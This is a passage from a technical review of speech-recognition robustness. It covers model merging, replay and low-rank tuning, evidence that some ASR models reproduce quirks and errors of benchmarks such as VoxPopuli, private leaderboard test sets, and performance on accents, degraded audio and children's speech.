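The remedy that Wortsman and colleagues propose is to average each weight in the original model with the same weight in the fine-tuned one:

θ = (1 − α) · θ_original + α · θ_tuned

An α of 0 gives the original model and an α of 1 gives the tuned one. With CLIP, intermediate values kept or improved the tuned model's ImageNet accuracy and raised accuracy on the five shifted sets by 1 to 9 points over the original. An α of 0.5 was close to the best in most experiments. The averaged model takes no longer to run than the original or the tuned model.

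Gündüz averaged the second Turkish model with the original, trying five values of α. Giving the original more weight steadily worsened WER on YouTube broadcasts and made almost no difference on Fleurs. But the fine-tuned model had lost little robustness, so averaging had little to restore. An earlier attempt averaged two fine-tuned Turkish models without the original. On the noisy Fleurs test, the average did not beat the better of the two.

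The Portuguese study is a stronger test. Carvalho and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all ten corpora together. They also fine-tuned ten models, one on each corpus, and combined them in 11 ways. The table gives error rates, in percent, for the original model, the jointly tuned model and three of the combinations.

| Model | Familiar European Portuguese | Unfamiliar European Portuguese | Brazilian Portuguese | English | 21 languages |
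| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original Whisper | 15.6 | 25.2 | 22.2 | 7.2 | 12.1 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 8.5 | 17.7 | 27.0 | 8.8 | 16.3 |
| Average, including the original | 11.3 | 18.0 | 21.6 | 7.1 | 11.7 |
| TSV-M | 9.4 | 16.1 | 22.1 | 7.2 | 13.5 |
| TIES | 10.5 | 17.8 | 27.6 | 8.8 | 19.8 |

Simple averaging kept most of the gain on European Portuguese and removed the losses elsewhere. TSV-M, which keeps the strongest components of each model's changes and reduces the overlap between them, did even better on European Portuguese but lost some accuracy in other languages. TIES, which is designed to resolve conflicts between the changes, did at least as much damage as joint fine-tuning.

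Part of the benefit may come from gentler training. Joint fine-tuning ran for ten passes through the data, while the separate models had three passes each at a fifth of the learning rate. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TIES combined the same ten models and still did badly.

Merging models can also improve accuracy on the target domain. *Selective Attention Merging for low resource tasks* (2025) merged a Whisper model tuned on 100 hours of LibriSpeech with one tuned on children's speech. The benefit was greatest when child speech was scarce, and with one hour of it, merging cut a small model's errors on children's speech by 14%.

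### Replaying broad data

Another remedy is to mix some of the original training data, or similar data, into the fine-tuning data. Whisper's training data is private, so developers have to use a substitute.

Akeret's experiment included a smaller test of replay. After the first 785 hours of fine-tuning, further training on only documentaries and online videos raised WER from 25.6% to 26.4%. When Akeret instead trained the 785-hour model on old and new material together, WER stayed at 25.6%. The mixed run also used half the learning rate and more steps, so replay may not fully explain the difference. The mixed run preserved what the model had learned from earlier fine-tuning, but this doesn't show that replay would preserve Whisper's original abilities.

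The first Turkish model partly recovered after Gündüz trained it further, first on speech with artificial noise and echo, then on a broader mixture of sources. Its deficit on the noisy Fleurs test fell from 2.6 points to 1.3. This suggests that varied data can reverse some of the loss, although the added noise may also have helped.

Developers can also adapt a recognizer built on a large language model to a new domain using text alone. *Closing the Speech-Text Gap with Limited Audio for Effective Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that training on transcribed banking speech improved a recognizer on banking but made it worse on its original test set. Training on text, or on batches that mixed text with some speech, also improved it on banking and limited the decline on the original test set.

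### Low-rank updates

Low-rank adaptation replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + s · PQ

where P and Q are two thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. Training changes only P and Q. For a matrix of 1,280 by 1,280 numbers, the size of many in Whisper large-v3, a rank of 64 means training about 164,000 numbers instead of 1.6 million.

Training fewer parameters doesn't guarantee that a model's behavior changes less. In Gündüz's comparison with MMS, fine-tuning updated only 2% of Whisper's parameters, but its WER on unfamiliar recordings still rose. The scaling factor, s, may matter more. Akeret's early models used an s of 2 and began to repeat and invent text after about one pass through the data. These faults disappeared in later runs with an s of 0.2. Akeret attributes the faults to the scaling, but the later runs also used larger batches and masked parts of the audio, among other changes.

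A direct comparison would tune the same model on the same data with full fine-tuning and with low-rank updates, then test both versions on other kinds of speech. Akeret trained both kinds of model but tested them only on Swiss German. A clear advantage of low-rank updates is that developers can store them separately and switch them off to get the original model back, but the system then has to recognize which recordings belong to the tuned domain. Gündüz merged the updates into the Turkish models' weights, so those models used them on every recording.

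## Testing whether models have learned the benchmark

Akeret's Swiss German experiment suggested that a fine-tuned recognizer can lower its WER by learning how a test's transcribers write. If a recognizer trained on many corpora can identify a recording's benchmark from the audio, it can write the transcript in that benchmark's style, including the transcribers' mistakes. Its WER would then fall on several tests without any improvement on other speech.

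In *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open recognizers for this behavior. They call it benchmark optimization, meaning gains in a reported score that come from peculiarities of the benchmark rather than from better transcription. They found places where the audio gives no reason to prefer the reference's exact wording and counted how often each model produced it anyway. Most of the tests used VoxPopuli, the European Parliament recordings, and some used LibriSpeech.

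The researchers work at Hume AI, which sells voice models and runs its own benchmark, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (Ayllon, Baird and colleagues, 2026). The company therefore has an interest in showing that existing benchmarks are unreliable. But the code is public, so others can check the results.

### Errors in the reference transcripts

In one VoxPopuli clip, the speaker begins "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference transcript leaves out "Thank you". A recognizer that correctly transcribes those two words gets two errors, while one that omits them gets none.

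Such mistakes are common in VoxPopuli. Artificial Analysis' *AA-WER v2.0* (2026) describes correcting the transcripts of 628 clips by hand. With the corrected transcripts, the recognizers' average WER fell by 3.5 points and Whisper large-v3's fell by 5.1. Only Google's Chirp 2 scored worse.

To find errors in the reference transcripts automatically, Lebryk and colleagues ran four recognizers and flagged every place where all four differed from the transcript in the same way. This flagged 1,113 errors in 745 clips: 586 wrong words, 441 missing words and 86 added words. In clips that people had also corrected, 93% of the flagged errors were among the human corrections.

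The researchers then calculated each model's accept-reference rate:

accept-reference rate = places where the model writes the reference's wording / places tested

In this test, a high rate means a model often reproduces the benchmark's errors. The table gives the rates in percent for the flagged errors and for a smaller set of errors that people marked.

| Recognizer | Errors flagged by the panel | Errors marked by people |
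| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 52 |
| Canary-Qwen (NVIDIA) | 23 | 41 |
| Granite Speech (IBM) | 21 | 42 |
| Higgs Audio (Boson AI) | 21 | 39 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | 19 | 38 |
| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | 18 | 38 |
| Qwen3-ASR (Alibaba) | 9 | 19 |
| Moonshine (Moonshine AI) | 6 | 14 |
| Voxtral (Mistral) | 4 | 9 |
| Kimi-Audio (Moonshot) | 3 | 7 |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 2 | 8 |

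The first six models also have the six lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more reproduced at most 10% of the flagged errors. Reproducing an error lowers a model's WER, which explains part of this pattern.

The choice of panel could have biased the result, since all four members (Qwen3-ASR, Moonshine, Voxtral and Kimi-Audio) have low rates. The researchers scored each member only on errors that the other three had flagged, but models that tend to produce similar transcripts could still favor one another. The human corrections make this explanation unlikely. Rates on those corrections are about twice as high or more, but the same six models have the highest rates, and Whisper, which was not on the panel, still has one of the lowest.

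### Silenced numbers

Lebryk and colleagues also created their own errors by silencing a spoken number, then checked whether the model still wrote it. They chose numbers because they can rarely be guessed from the rest of a sentence. They silenced every mention of the number in the clip, along with 120 milliseconds on either side, so that no trace of it remained.

In *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird silenced numbers in recordings and checked whether models still transcribed them. One of the 11 models still wrote "2011" when the year was silenced in a speech about amendments to the 2011 draft budget. On LibriSpeech, some of the best-scoring models recovered 30% to 40% of the silenced numbers.

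A model could sometimes guess a number from the words around it. To see how much guessing mattered, the researchers looked only at the 62 of 92 VoxPopuli numbers that were hardest to predict from text. Cohere Transcribe's recovery rate rose from 27% to 36% and Canary-Qwen's from 14% to 24%, whereas the rates should have dropped if the models had been guessing from the text. Moonshine recovered none of these numbers, and Qwen3-ASR and Kimi-Audio recovered 7%.

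A second measure, audio lift, shows how much the remaining sound helps a model predict the number:

λ(r) = [log p(r | x) − log p(r | x₀)] / c

Here r is the number as written in the reference transcript, c is its length in characters, and x is the clip with the number silenced. x₀ is the same clip with all its sound removed, so p(r | x₀) is the probability the model assigns to the number from the transcript's preceding words alone. Cohere Transcribe had an average lift of 1.52 on VoxPopuli. For a four-character number such as "2011", this means the surrounding audio makes the number e^(1.52 × 4), or about 440, times as likely.

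A positive lift doesn't by itself show that a model has learned the benchmark, because the audio also contains the words after the number, which can legitimately narrow the possibilities. Whisper has a lift of 0.70 even though it rarely reproduces reference errors. A more informative test is whether the lift falls when a different voice says the same sentence.

### Spellings that sound alike

The third test uses words with two spellings and one pronunciation. VoxPopuli's reference transcripts always use "Mr", while LibriSpeech's use "Mister". LibriSpeech also uses either "any one" or "anyone", depending on the book.

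For each pair, the researchers calculated how often a model matched the reference when the reference used one spelling and how often when it used the other. They call the lower of the two figures the switch rate. A model that always writes "Mr" is right every time on VoxPopuli and never on LibriSpeech, so its switch rate is 0%. A model that chooses at random can be expected to score at most 50%.

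Six of the 11 models scored significantly above 50% on "Mr" and "Mister", and eight scored above 50% on "any one" and "anyone". Some models reached about 90%. Six models wrote "any one" as two words in a LibriSpeech sentence about not shooting "any one", but only two did so in another about what "anyone else" understood at the time.

This is the weakest evidence of the three, because "any one" is an older spelling and a model might choose it when the rest of the sentence is old-fashioned. Similarly, parliamentary debates and novels differ in vocabulary as well as sound. Ayllon and colleagues, who reported an earlier version of the tests, describe this switching as broader but less severe than reproducing errors.

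The tests also pick out somewhat different models. Phi-4 never writes "Mister", so its switch rate is zero, but it reproduces 19% of the flagged reference errors.

### New recordings and cloned voices

A model might reproduce VoxPopuli's errors because it has learned how the Parliament's speeches are usually written up, in which case it would make similar errors on new speeches. To check, Lebryk and colleagues collected parliamentary recordings from June 2026, after all the models had finished training, and produced reference transcripts using VoxPopuli's original procedure. The new transcripts had the same kinds of errors, including missing courtesies.

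On VoxPopuli, the six best-scoring models reproduced an average of 22.1% of the flagged errors, against 4.7% for the other five. On the new recordings, the averages were 14.5% and 10.7%, so the gap shrank from about 17 points to 4.

The increase for the other five models suggests that some of the new errors were easier to reproduce for ordinary reasons, perhaps because the words were hard to hear. Phi-4 was an exception among the best-scoring models, with a rate of 19% on both sets. It may have learned a pattern that applies to parliamentary speech in general.

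The new recordings contain different sentences, so the researchers also had a speech synthesizer read the same sentences in different voices. They used clones of VoxPopuli test speakers, clones of speakers from the new recordings, and generic voices unconnected to the Parliament. They kept a synthetic clip only if at least one of the 11 models transcribed it perfectly.

For the "Thank you" clip, six of the 11 models left those words out of their transcripts of the original recording, and five left them out when a clone of the speaker's voice said them. Only Phi-4 left them out when the voice belonged to a new parliamentary speaker, and all 11 models transcribed them when the voice was generic.

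The broader test gave similar results. Models reproduced errors about as often with the cloned voice of a different VoxPopuli speaker as with the original audio, and many did so less often with generic voices. The models therefore can't have been relying only on a memory of one person saying one sentence. Memory of the text alone can't explain the difference between voices either, because the words were the same in each.

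Audio lift for silenced numbers also depended on the voice. The figures below are averages over 115 sentences.

| Recognizer | Original recording | Clone of VoxPopuli speaker | Clone of new parliamentary speaker | Generic voice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Canary-Qwen | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Higgs Audio | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
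| Phi-4-Multimodal | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Granite Speech | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.01 |

With the generic voice, Cohere Transcribe's advantage on a four-character number falls from a factor of about 440 to about 9. Whisper's advantage rises with synthetic voices, so synthesis itself probably does not cause the drops in other models.

The number test gives weaker evidence of benchmark learning for models other than Cohere Transcribe and Canary-Qwen. Cohere Transcribe recovered 18.5% of silenced numbers in one set of VoxPopuli clips and 7.4% in the new parliamentary recordings. Granite recovered 5.1% and 6.2%, respectively, which gives no sign that it had learned anything specific to VoxPopuli's numbers.

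For LibriSpeech, the researchers gathered 2026 recordings by 14 people who had only recently begun reading for LibriVox. Several models recovered fewer silenced numbers from these recordings than from LibriSpeech.

### Switching the behavior on and off

In the "Thank you" example, a model may be unable to detect the missing words in the audio. Lebryk and colleagues tested this by cutting VoxPopuli clips down to the disputed words and about one word on either side. They also tested whole clips with eight seconds of ordinary conversation added at the end. The table shows the percentage of flagged errors that the six best-scoring models reproduced.

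| Recognizer | Whole clip | Clip cut short | Conversation added | Steering direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 20 | 14 |
| Higgs Audio | 21 | 12 | 3 | – |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 |

All six models reproduced far fewer errors when given less of the clip, so they could often recognize the disputed words. Adding conversational audio also removed most of the reproduced errors in every model except Granite, even though the original speech was unchanged. Adding eight seconds of other VoxPopuli audio made no difference.

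The reverse also worked, but less strongly. Adding a piece of VoxPopuli audio to clones of new parliamentary speakers, rather than adding conversation, raised the accept-reference rate by 10 points for Phi-4, 9 for Canary-Qwen, 7 for Higgs Audio and Cohere Transcribe, and 4 for Parakeet. With generic voices, the effect was under 2 points for Phi-4 and Cohere Transcribe and absent in the other models. Apparently, the main recording must already resemble the benchmark in some way for the added audio to have much effect.

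With noise added at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, Canary-Qwen's accept-reference rate fell from 22% to 3% and Parakeet's from 17% to 4%, while Cohere Transcribe's stayed at 29%. A new test made by adding noise to VoxPopuli could therefore have the same problem for some models but not for others.

The table's last column comes from steering, which means changing a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a clip. The researchers took 22 clips of new parliamentary speech and made two versions of each, one followed by VoxPopuli audio and one by an audiobook. They averaged the encoder's activations over the original part of each clip, where the speech was identical, and took the difference:

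d = mean(activations with VoxPopuli added) − mean(activations with audiobook added)

The direction d represents how nearby VoxPopuli audio changes the encoder's processing of other speech. Removing it from one layer almost eliminated the behavior in Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen and Parakeet. The models then transcribed the audio more accurately, with WER against the panel's corrected transcripts falling by 25% to 40%, but their WER against VoxPopuli's original references rose.

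Adding d to clips in generic voices had a smaller effect, raising the accept-reference rate from 2% to 7% in Cohere Transcribe and from 1% to 11% in Canary-Qwen. Random changes of the same size did nothing. Removing d had no effect on Phi-4, and the method made Higgs Audio's transcripts too poor to use.

Phi-4's behavior may come mainly from its decoder. When asked to translate clips into Spanish, it included the opening courtesy in 61% of translations but in none of its English transcripts. Granite included it in 39% of translations and none of its transcripts. Both models evidently detected words that they left out when transcribing.

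### Effect on scores and ordinary use

The flagged errors affect about 3% of the words in VoxPopuli's references. Cohere Transcribe reproduces 30% of these errors and Whisper large-v3 reproduces 2%, which gives Cohere Transcribe an advantage of roughly 0.03 × (30 − 2), or 0.8 points of WER.

Cohere (2026) reports a VoxPopuli WER of 5.87% for Cohere Transcribe and 9.54% for Whisper large-v3. By this estimate, reproducing reference errors accounts for a little under a quarter of the 3.7-point gap. The true share is probably larger, because the panel flagged only errors on which all four members agreed. But Cohere Transcribe may well also be more accurate than Whisper on this kind of speech.

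Less than a point could still reorder the top of a leaderboard, since the six best-scoring models on VoxPopuli are within half a point of one another. Lebryk and colleagues calculate that any model with a WER below 3% must be reproducing some annotation errors. *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) likewise argues that models have reached the limit set by annotation errors on several test sets, so the Qwen developers built internal tests. Similar concerns led Hugging Face to add the private test sets described in *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026).

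There is little sign that the behavior harms transcription in general, since it mostly disappears when a voice or recording doesn't resemble the benchmark. The clearest exception is new parliamentary speeches, whose transcripts would still have some of the omissions. Cohere reports that trained annotators rated its model's transcripts highly on real-world recordings, though this was the company's own evaluation. Benchmark optimization mainly makes a model's score overstate how well it performs elsewhere, but the model may still be good.

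### Possible causes in training

Lebryk and colleagues studied finished models, so they can't tell what in training produced the behavior. One possible cause was that 40% of the test speakers in the Hugging Face version of VoxPopuli also appear in the training portion. But the models that reproduced the most errors did so at a rate of 22% for these speakers and 26% for the others, so training on a test speaker's voice didn't make them more likely to reproduce errors.

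The amount of training data may also affect accept-reference rates. Most of the models with high rates were trained on less than a million hours, including Cohere Transcribe with 500,000. Qwen3-ASR, with a rate of 9%, was trained on about 40 million. A very large training set might reduce the influence of any one benchmark's quirks.

This is only a loose correlation across 11 models, with exceptions in both directions. Moonshine has a rate of 6%, although *Moonshine v2* (2026) reports only about 300,000 hours of training data. Phi-4 has a rate of 19%, although *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) reports about 2 million hours of speech paired with text in pre-training, plus about 40,000 hours for learning recognition.

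Moonshine's low rate may have more to do with its training corpora. *Moonshine* (Jeffries, King and colleagues, 2024) lists the model's public training sets, and VoxPopuli isn't among them. By contrast, *Granite-speech* (2025) includes VoxPopuli in the training data for earlier Granite models. Using VoxPopuli's training portion would expose a recognizer to many transcripts with the same kinds of omissions as the test set. That exposure would be a side effect of in-domain training and wouldn't require test recordings to leak.

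The amount of such data could also matter. *VoxPopuli* has 543 hours of transcribed English, which would make up about 0.1% of a 500,000-hour collection but only 0.001% of 40 million hours. Another difference is that Qwen3-ASR's 40 million hours have machine-generated transcripts, which are less likely to copy the omissions of human editors. Nobody has yet trained the same recognizer with and without VoxPopuli to separate these explanations.

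Test recordings may also have leaked into the training data. Cohere checked its training audio for overlap with test sets but doesn't describe its method or results. Another possible cause is that developers chose between versions of a model by their benchmark scores, which would favor versions that reproduce errors even if no test recording was in the training data.

### Test transcripts in language models

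Many recent recognizers use a large language model as their decoder, and that model may have been trained on the test transcripts before it processed any speech. LibriSpeech's sentences come from books on Project Gutenberg, and many of Common Voice's come from Wikipedia. Developers often train language models on text from both sites.

Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a widely used collection of training text, for sentences from two speech benchmarks. They found 6,873 of the 11,126 sentences in LibriSpeech's development and test sets, and 10,388 of the 32,796 in Common Voice's English development and test sets.

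To measure the effect, researchers trained pairs of language models from scratch. In each pair, only one model's training data included 82 books containing LibriSpeech test or development sentences. That model consistently gave the leaked sentences a higher probability. The difference was greatest for the largest model, which had 6.9 billion parameters, and didn't shrink as the researchers added more training text. Using 82 books from LibriSpeech's training portion instead had much less effect, so additional training on old books doesn't fully explain the result.

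The researchers then attached the 6.9-billion-parameter models to a speech encoder and trained a small connecting network on LibriSpeech. The leak still made the test sentences more probable, but it had no consistent effect on WER. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Test sentences | WER without the leak (%) | WER with the leak (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| test-clean, leaked | 3.94 | 3.50 |
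| test-clean, not leaked | 3.96 | 3.61 |
| test-other, leaked | 6.85 | 6.97 |
| test-other, not leaked | 6.88 | 6.89 |

On test-clean, WER fell almost as much for sentences that hadn't leaked as for those that had. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the changes in probability were too small to change which transcript the recognizer chose. However, the language models in these recognizers were trained on each book only once, and commercial models may have been trained on the same book several times.

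Leaked text therefore probably doesn't explain much of what Lebryk and colleagues found. It also can't explain the highest accept-reference rate, which belongs to Cohere's recognizer, because Cohere trained that model from scratch with a small decoder and no pre-trained language model.

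## Testing broad models on difficult and private recordings

A model that has learned the particular features of a benchmark loses that advantage on new recordings. Recent tests use private recordings, artificially damaged audio, and speakers such as young children, who appear in few training sets. If a broad model fails on one of these tests because that kind of speech was rare in its training data, a broader collection should help, but if such speech was common, adding variety probably won't be enough. Most developers don't publish their training data, so evidence about how common it was is usually indirect.

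### Leaderboard averages

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, runs a public ranking of speech recognizers. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for 86 systems as of 27 March 2026. The main ranking averages WER over eight sets of short English clips, including both LibriSpeech sets, AMI's meetings, TED talks, European Parliament speeches and earnings calls. A separate ranking uses longer recordings of talks, earnings calls and the CORAAL interviews.

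| Recognizer | Average WER, short clips (%) | Average WER, long recordings (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cohere Transcribe | 5.42 | 9.73 |
| Canary-Qwen (NVIDIA) | 5.63 | 11.2 |
| Scribe v2 (ElevenLabs) | 5.83 | 7.32 |
| Universal 3 Pro (AssemblyAI) | 6.21 | 8.34 |
| Parakeet v3 (NVIDIA) | 6.32 | 10.7 |
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 7.44 | 11.2 |

Canary-Qwen leads Whisper by 1.8 points on short clips, but the two are level on long recordings. Canary-Qwen reproduces errors in VoxPopuli's transcripts, but this accounts for less than 0.1 points of its lead when averaged over eight sets.

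The way each system splits long audio is a likelier reason, and some systems can process more of it at once. Srivastav and colleagues also point to fillers and false starts, which are more common in long recordings. They suggest that the closed commercial systems, which lead this ranking, may have had extra tuning for such material. A good score on long recordings could therefore come from broad training, in-domain tuning or better handling of long files.

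### Private test sets

In May 2026, Hugging Face added 11 private English test sets to the leaderboard, with about 30 hours of speech in total. The data companies Appen and DataoceanAI supplied them. Six sets contain read speech by Australian, British, Canadian, Indian and American speakers, and five contain conversations among American, British and Indian speakers.

Developers submit a model, and Hugging Face runs it on recordings the developers never receive. It publishes an overall average and separate averages for read speech, conversation, American accents and other accents. It withholds the scores on individual sets so that developers can't raise their average by targeting one supplier or accent.

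The two accent averages are hard to compare because three of the five American sets are conversations, compared with two of the six others. A recognizer that handled every accent equally well would probably score worse on the American sets. Comparing accents on read speech alone would avoid this problem, but the site doesn't publish those figures.

The default ranking still uses only public recordings. Visitors can choose to include the private sets, and a column then shows how many places each model has moved.

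Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, objected in a comment on the announcement that both suppliers also sell training data to companies that build recognizers. Appen (2026) describes its sets as off-limits to model developers, and Hugging Face asked both suppliers not to give the test recordings to clients. But a client could still train on other recordings from the same supplier, made in much the same way. Hugging Face accepts that this could help a model. It used two suppliers partly to limit the advantage, and gives the risk as a reason for leaving the private sets out of the default ranking. A good score on the private sets is therefore strong evidence that a model didn't train on the test recordings, but weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar speech.

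The first private sets covered only five national accents. In November 2026, Bezzam (2026) announced two more in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, a joint post with the company Liva AI.

### Accents

Models that perform similarly on the leaderboard's public sets can differ widely on unfamiliar accents. *How biased is Whisper* (2025) ranks 16 versions of Whisper on those public sets and on two collections of accented speech, EdAcc and part of AfriSpeech. EdAcc contains video calls between people with more than 40 English accents. The AfriSpeech portion has 20 African accents, most from speakers of Nigerian languages.

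| Whisper version | Rank on leaderboard sets | Rank on EdAcc | Rank on AfriSpeech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| large-v3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Distilled large-v3 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| large-v3-turbo | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Distilled large-v2 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Medium, multilingual | 7 | 8 | 5 |

Whisper's smaller distilled copies drop several places in the rankings on African accents. Their decoders learned from far less speech than the original's, all of it in English. The article leaves open whether the cause is the copying process or the English-only training. The turbo version also has a small decoder, but OpenAI trained it on multilingual speech, and it ranks second on both accent collections. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that a small decoder isn't the main problem, because ranks don't show how large the differences in error rate are.

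Training on more languages may help with accents while slightly reducing accuracy on other English speech. The average leaderboard WER of NVIDIA's Parakeet rose from 6.05% in the English-only version to 6.32% in the next version, which covers 25 languages.

In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested seven speech recognizers on accents in two languages as part of WildASR, a benchmark they built from human speech. They work at Boson AI, which makes the Higgs Audio recognizer, but all seven systems came from other companies. On English with non-native accents, the systems had error rates from 2.2% to 6.8%. On regional varieties of Mandarin, six had character error rates from 37.9% to 62.5%, while the seventh, Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, had 7.5%.

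Tay and colleagues think Qwen2-Audio did better because its training data covered Chinese more broadly. It also had the lowest error rate on older Chinese speakers, at 18.6%, compared with 34.0% or more for the others. Those recordings come from a corpus published in 2025, after Qwen2-Audio, so the model is unlikely to have trained on them. This supports the view that the other six models had too little regional and older Chinese speech in their training data, but whether more would have helped them is untested.

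The wording of the instructions given to the models may be part of the problem in Chinese. Tay and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ten differently worded requests to transcribe the same recordings. The standard deviation of its error rate across the ten requests was 13.7 points on accented Chinese, but never above 0.6 points in English. However, Whisper large-v3, which doesn't need a written request, still had an error rate of 51.0% on accented Chinese.

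### Damaged audio

Tay and colleagues degraded recordings in controlled ways to separate the effect of recording conditions from that of the words and speakers. They used recordings of sentences read aloud from Fleurs and of conversations from the data company MagicData. The table gives average English WERs for the seven systems.

| Recording | Read speech (%) | Conversation (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
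| Original | 4.1 | 19.9 |
| Echo | 9.5 | 31.9 |
| Distant microphone | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Landline compression | 10.4 | 20.5 |
| Mobile phone compression | 5.2 | 22.9 |
| Bursts of noise between words | 6.7 | 87.6 |
| Distortion from excessive volume | 15.6 | 30.6 |

Subtracting the first row from the others gives the increase in errors, the kind of measure Speech Robust Bench uses. A distant microphone increases errors more for read speech than for conversation, while echo increases them more for conversation. Results on one kind of speech are therefore a poor guide to how the same damage affects another.

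Even before any damage to the audio, conversation had almost five times the error rate of read speech. Web collections probably contain plenty of conversation, so rarity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some of the errors may also come from differences in how people transcribe fillers and unfinished words.

The noise bursts produced the largest increase. Tay and colleagues inserted three or five bursts of 0.2 or 0.4 seconds into each recording, adding at most two seconds of noise. In Japanese and Korean conversation, the average error rate rose above 100%, which means some models wrote many words nobody had spoken. Such regular bursts must be rare in any training set, but rarity alone can't explain the failure, because the same bursts had little effect on read English.

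People reviewing samples from WildASR had an average error rate of 4.7%, so most of the speech was intelligible. But that average covers the whole benchmark, and people may have done much worse on some kinds of audio damage than on others.

Averages can also hide severe failures on individual recordings. As Tay and colleagues added more echo, Qwen2-Audio's average WER rose gradually, but its 90th-percentile WER, which only the worst tenth of recordings exceed, rose faster.

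Recognizers with almost the same LibriSpeech score can differ greatly in heavy noise. *Mega-ASR* (Xie, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports results on LibriSpeech and on two noisy test sets. VOiCES consists of LibriSpeech recordings that other researchers replayed through loudspeakers in real rooms, and NOIZEUS is a small set of sentences with noise added at several signal-to-noise ratios.

| Recognizer | LibriSpeech test-clean (%) | VOiCES, room 1 (%) | VOiCES, room 3 (%) | NOIZEUS, 15 dB (%) | NOIZEUS, 0 dB (%) |
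| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kimi-Audio | 1.34 | 2.10 | 26.95 | 2.27 | 38.33 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 1.62 | 2.52 | 19.18 | 1.96 | 23.97 |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 1.75 | 10.97 | 46.68 | 2.64 | 62.40 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 1.78 | 2.85 | 25.68 | 2.17 | 34.71 |
| Parakeet v3 | 1.93 | 3.23 | 19.77 | 3.15 | 38.95 |
| Mega-ASR | 1.78 | 2.36 | 15.13 | 0.88 | 19.80 |

The test-clean scores differ by at most 0.6 points, while the scores in the heaviest noise range from 19.8% to 62.4%. GPT-4o Transcribe and Whisper score almost the same on test-clean and in mild noise, but GPT-4o Transcribe makes nearly twice as many errors as Whisper when the noise is as loud as the speech.

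Mega-ASR, in the last row, is a version of Qwen3-ASR that Xie and colleagues trained further on damaged speech. They started with mostly clean recordings from LibriSpeech, Common Voice and two Chinese corpora. A program then added up to five of seven effects, such as noise, echo, distance and dropouts, in 54 plausible combinations. The researchers removed clips with a WER above 70%, which had made training unstable, leaving about 2.4 million.

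The extra training cut errors by 21% in room 3 of VOiCES and by 17% in the loudest NOIZEUS noise. Qwen3-ASR probably hadn't learned all it could about damaged speech from its original training data, roughly 40 million hours of audio, because heavy damage was too rare in it. But about four-fifths of the errors remained even after training aimed at this problem, so some of the speech may be impossible to recover.

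Besides adding new data, Xie and colleagues trained the model in stages, from milder to more severe damage, then used reinforcement learning to reward better transcripts. When they fine-tuned it on the new clips without the early stages or the reinforcement learning, its average WER on VOiCES fell from 8.94% to 8.31%. The full method lowered it to 7.35%, so ordinary fine-tuning achieved only about 40% of the improvement. Some of the gain on VOiCES could also come from familiar voices, since both VOiCES and the new training clips draw on LibriSpeech, a problem NOIZEUS doesn't have.

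Training on damaged audio also made the model slightly worse on most of the ordinary English tests. WER rose from 6.25% to 7.44% on VoxPopuli and from 3.19% to 3.76% on English Fleurs. To avoid this, Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier to choose between the tuned model and the original for each recording. With the classifier, WER was 6.26% on VoxPopuli and 3.17% on Fleurs, and most of the improvement on damaged speech remained.

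Xie and colleagues argue that real recordings are difficult because they combine several kinds of damage, but their own test set gives only limited support for this. It includes 1,500 real recordings in English and Mandarin. Qwen3-ASR had an error rate of 3.30% on those with mixed damage, compared with 10.40% on recordings with only echo and 7.51% on recordings with only noise. The mixed recordings may have had milder damage, but a combination isn't always harder than a single effect.

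Olivier and Raj (2022) showed in *There is more than one kind of robustness* that Whisper's robustness to natural variation did not protect it against noise constructed to cause errors.

### Children's speech

Broad recognizers still do badly on young children's speech. *Benchmarking speech recognition for kids* (Wetstone, 2026) reports tests that the data science company DrivenData ran in mid-2025 on the medium-sized Whisper model without tuning and on KidWhisper, the version of Whisper tuned on child speech. The recordings came from four collections, including conversations with a robot, storytelling, and science lessons with a virtual tutor.

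WER ranged from 13% to 17% for children in grades three to five and from 70% to 76% for toddlers and preschoolers. The older children's rates may be artificially low because KidWhisper's training data included the science-tutor collection. The youngest group's speech is also especially hard to transcribe, since one of the collections includes children who were late to start talking.

Dialect made a large difference too. In the storytelling collection, which has 40 children aged three to five, Whisper's WER was 73% for speakers of African American English and 55% for the others. KidWhisper's was 66% and 49%, respectively. Its tuning on child speech seems to have lowered errors for both groups without closing the gap between them. The tuning data may have contained too little African American English. With only 20 children in that group, differences in age or storytelling ability could also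 have contributed to the gap.

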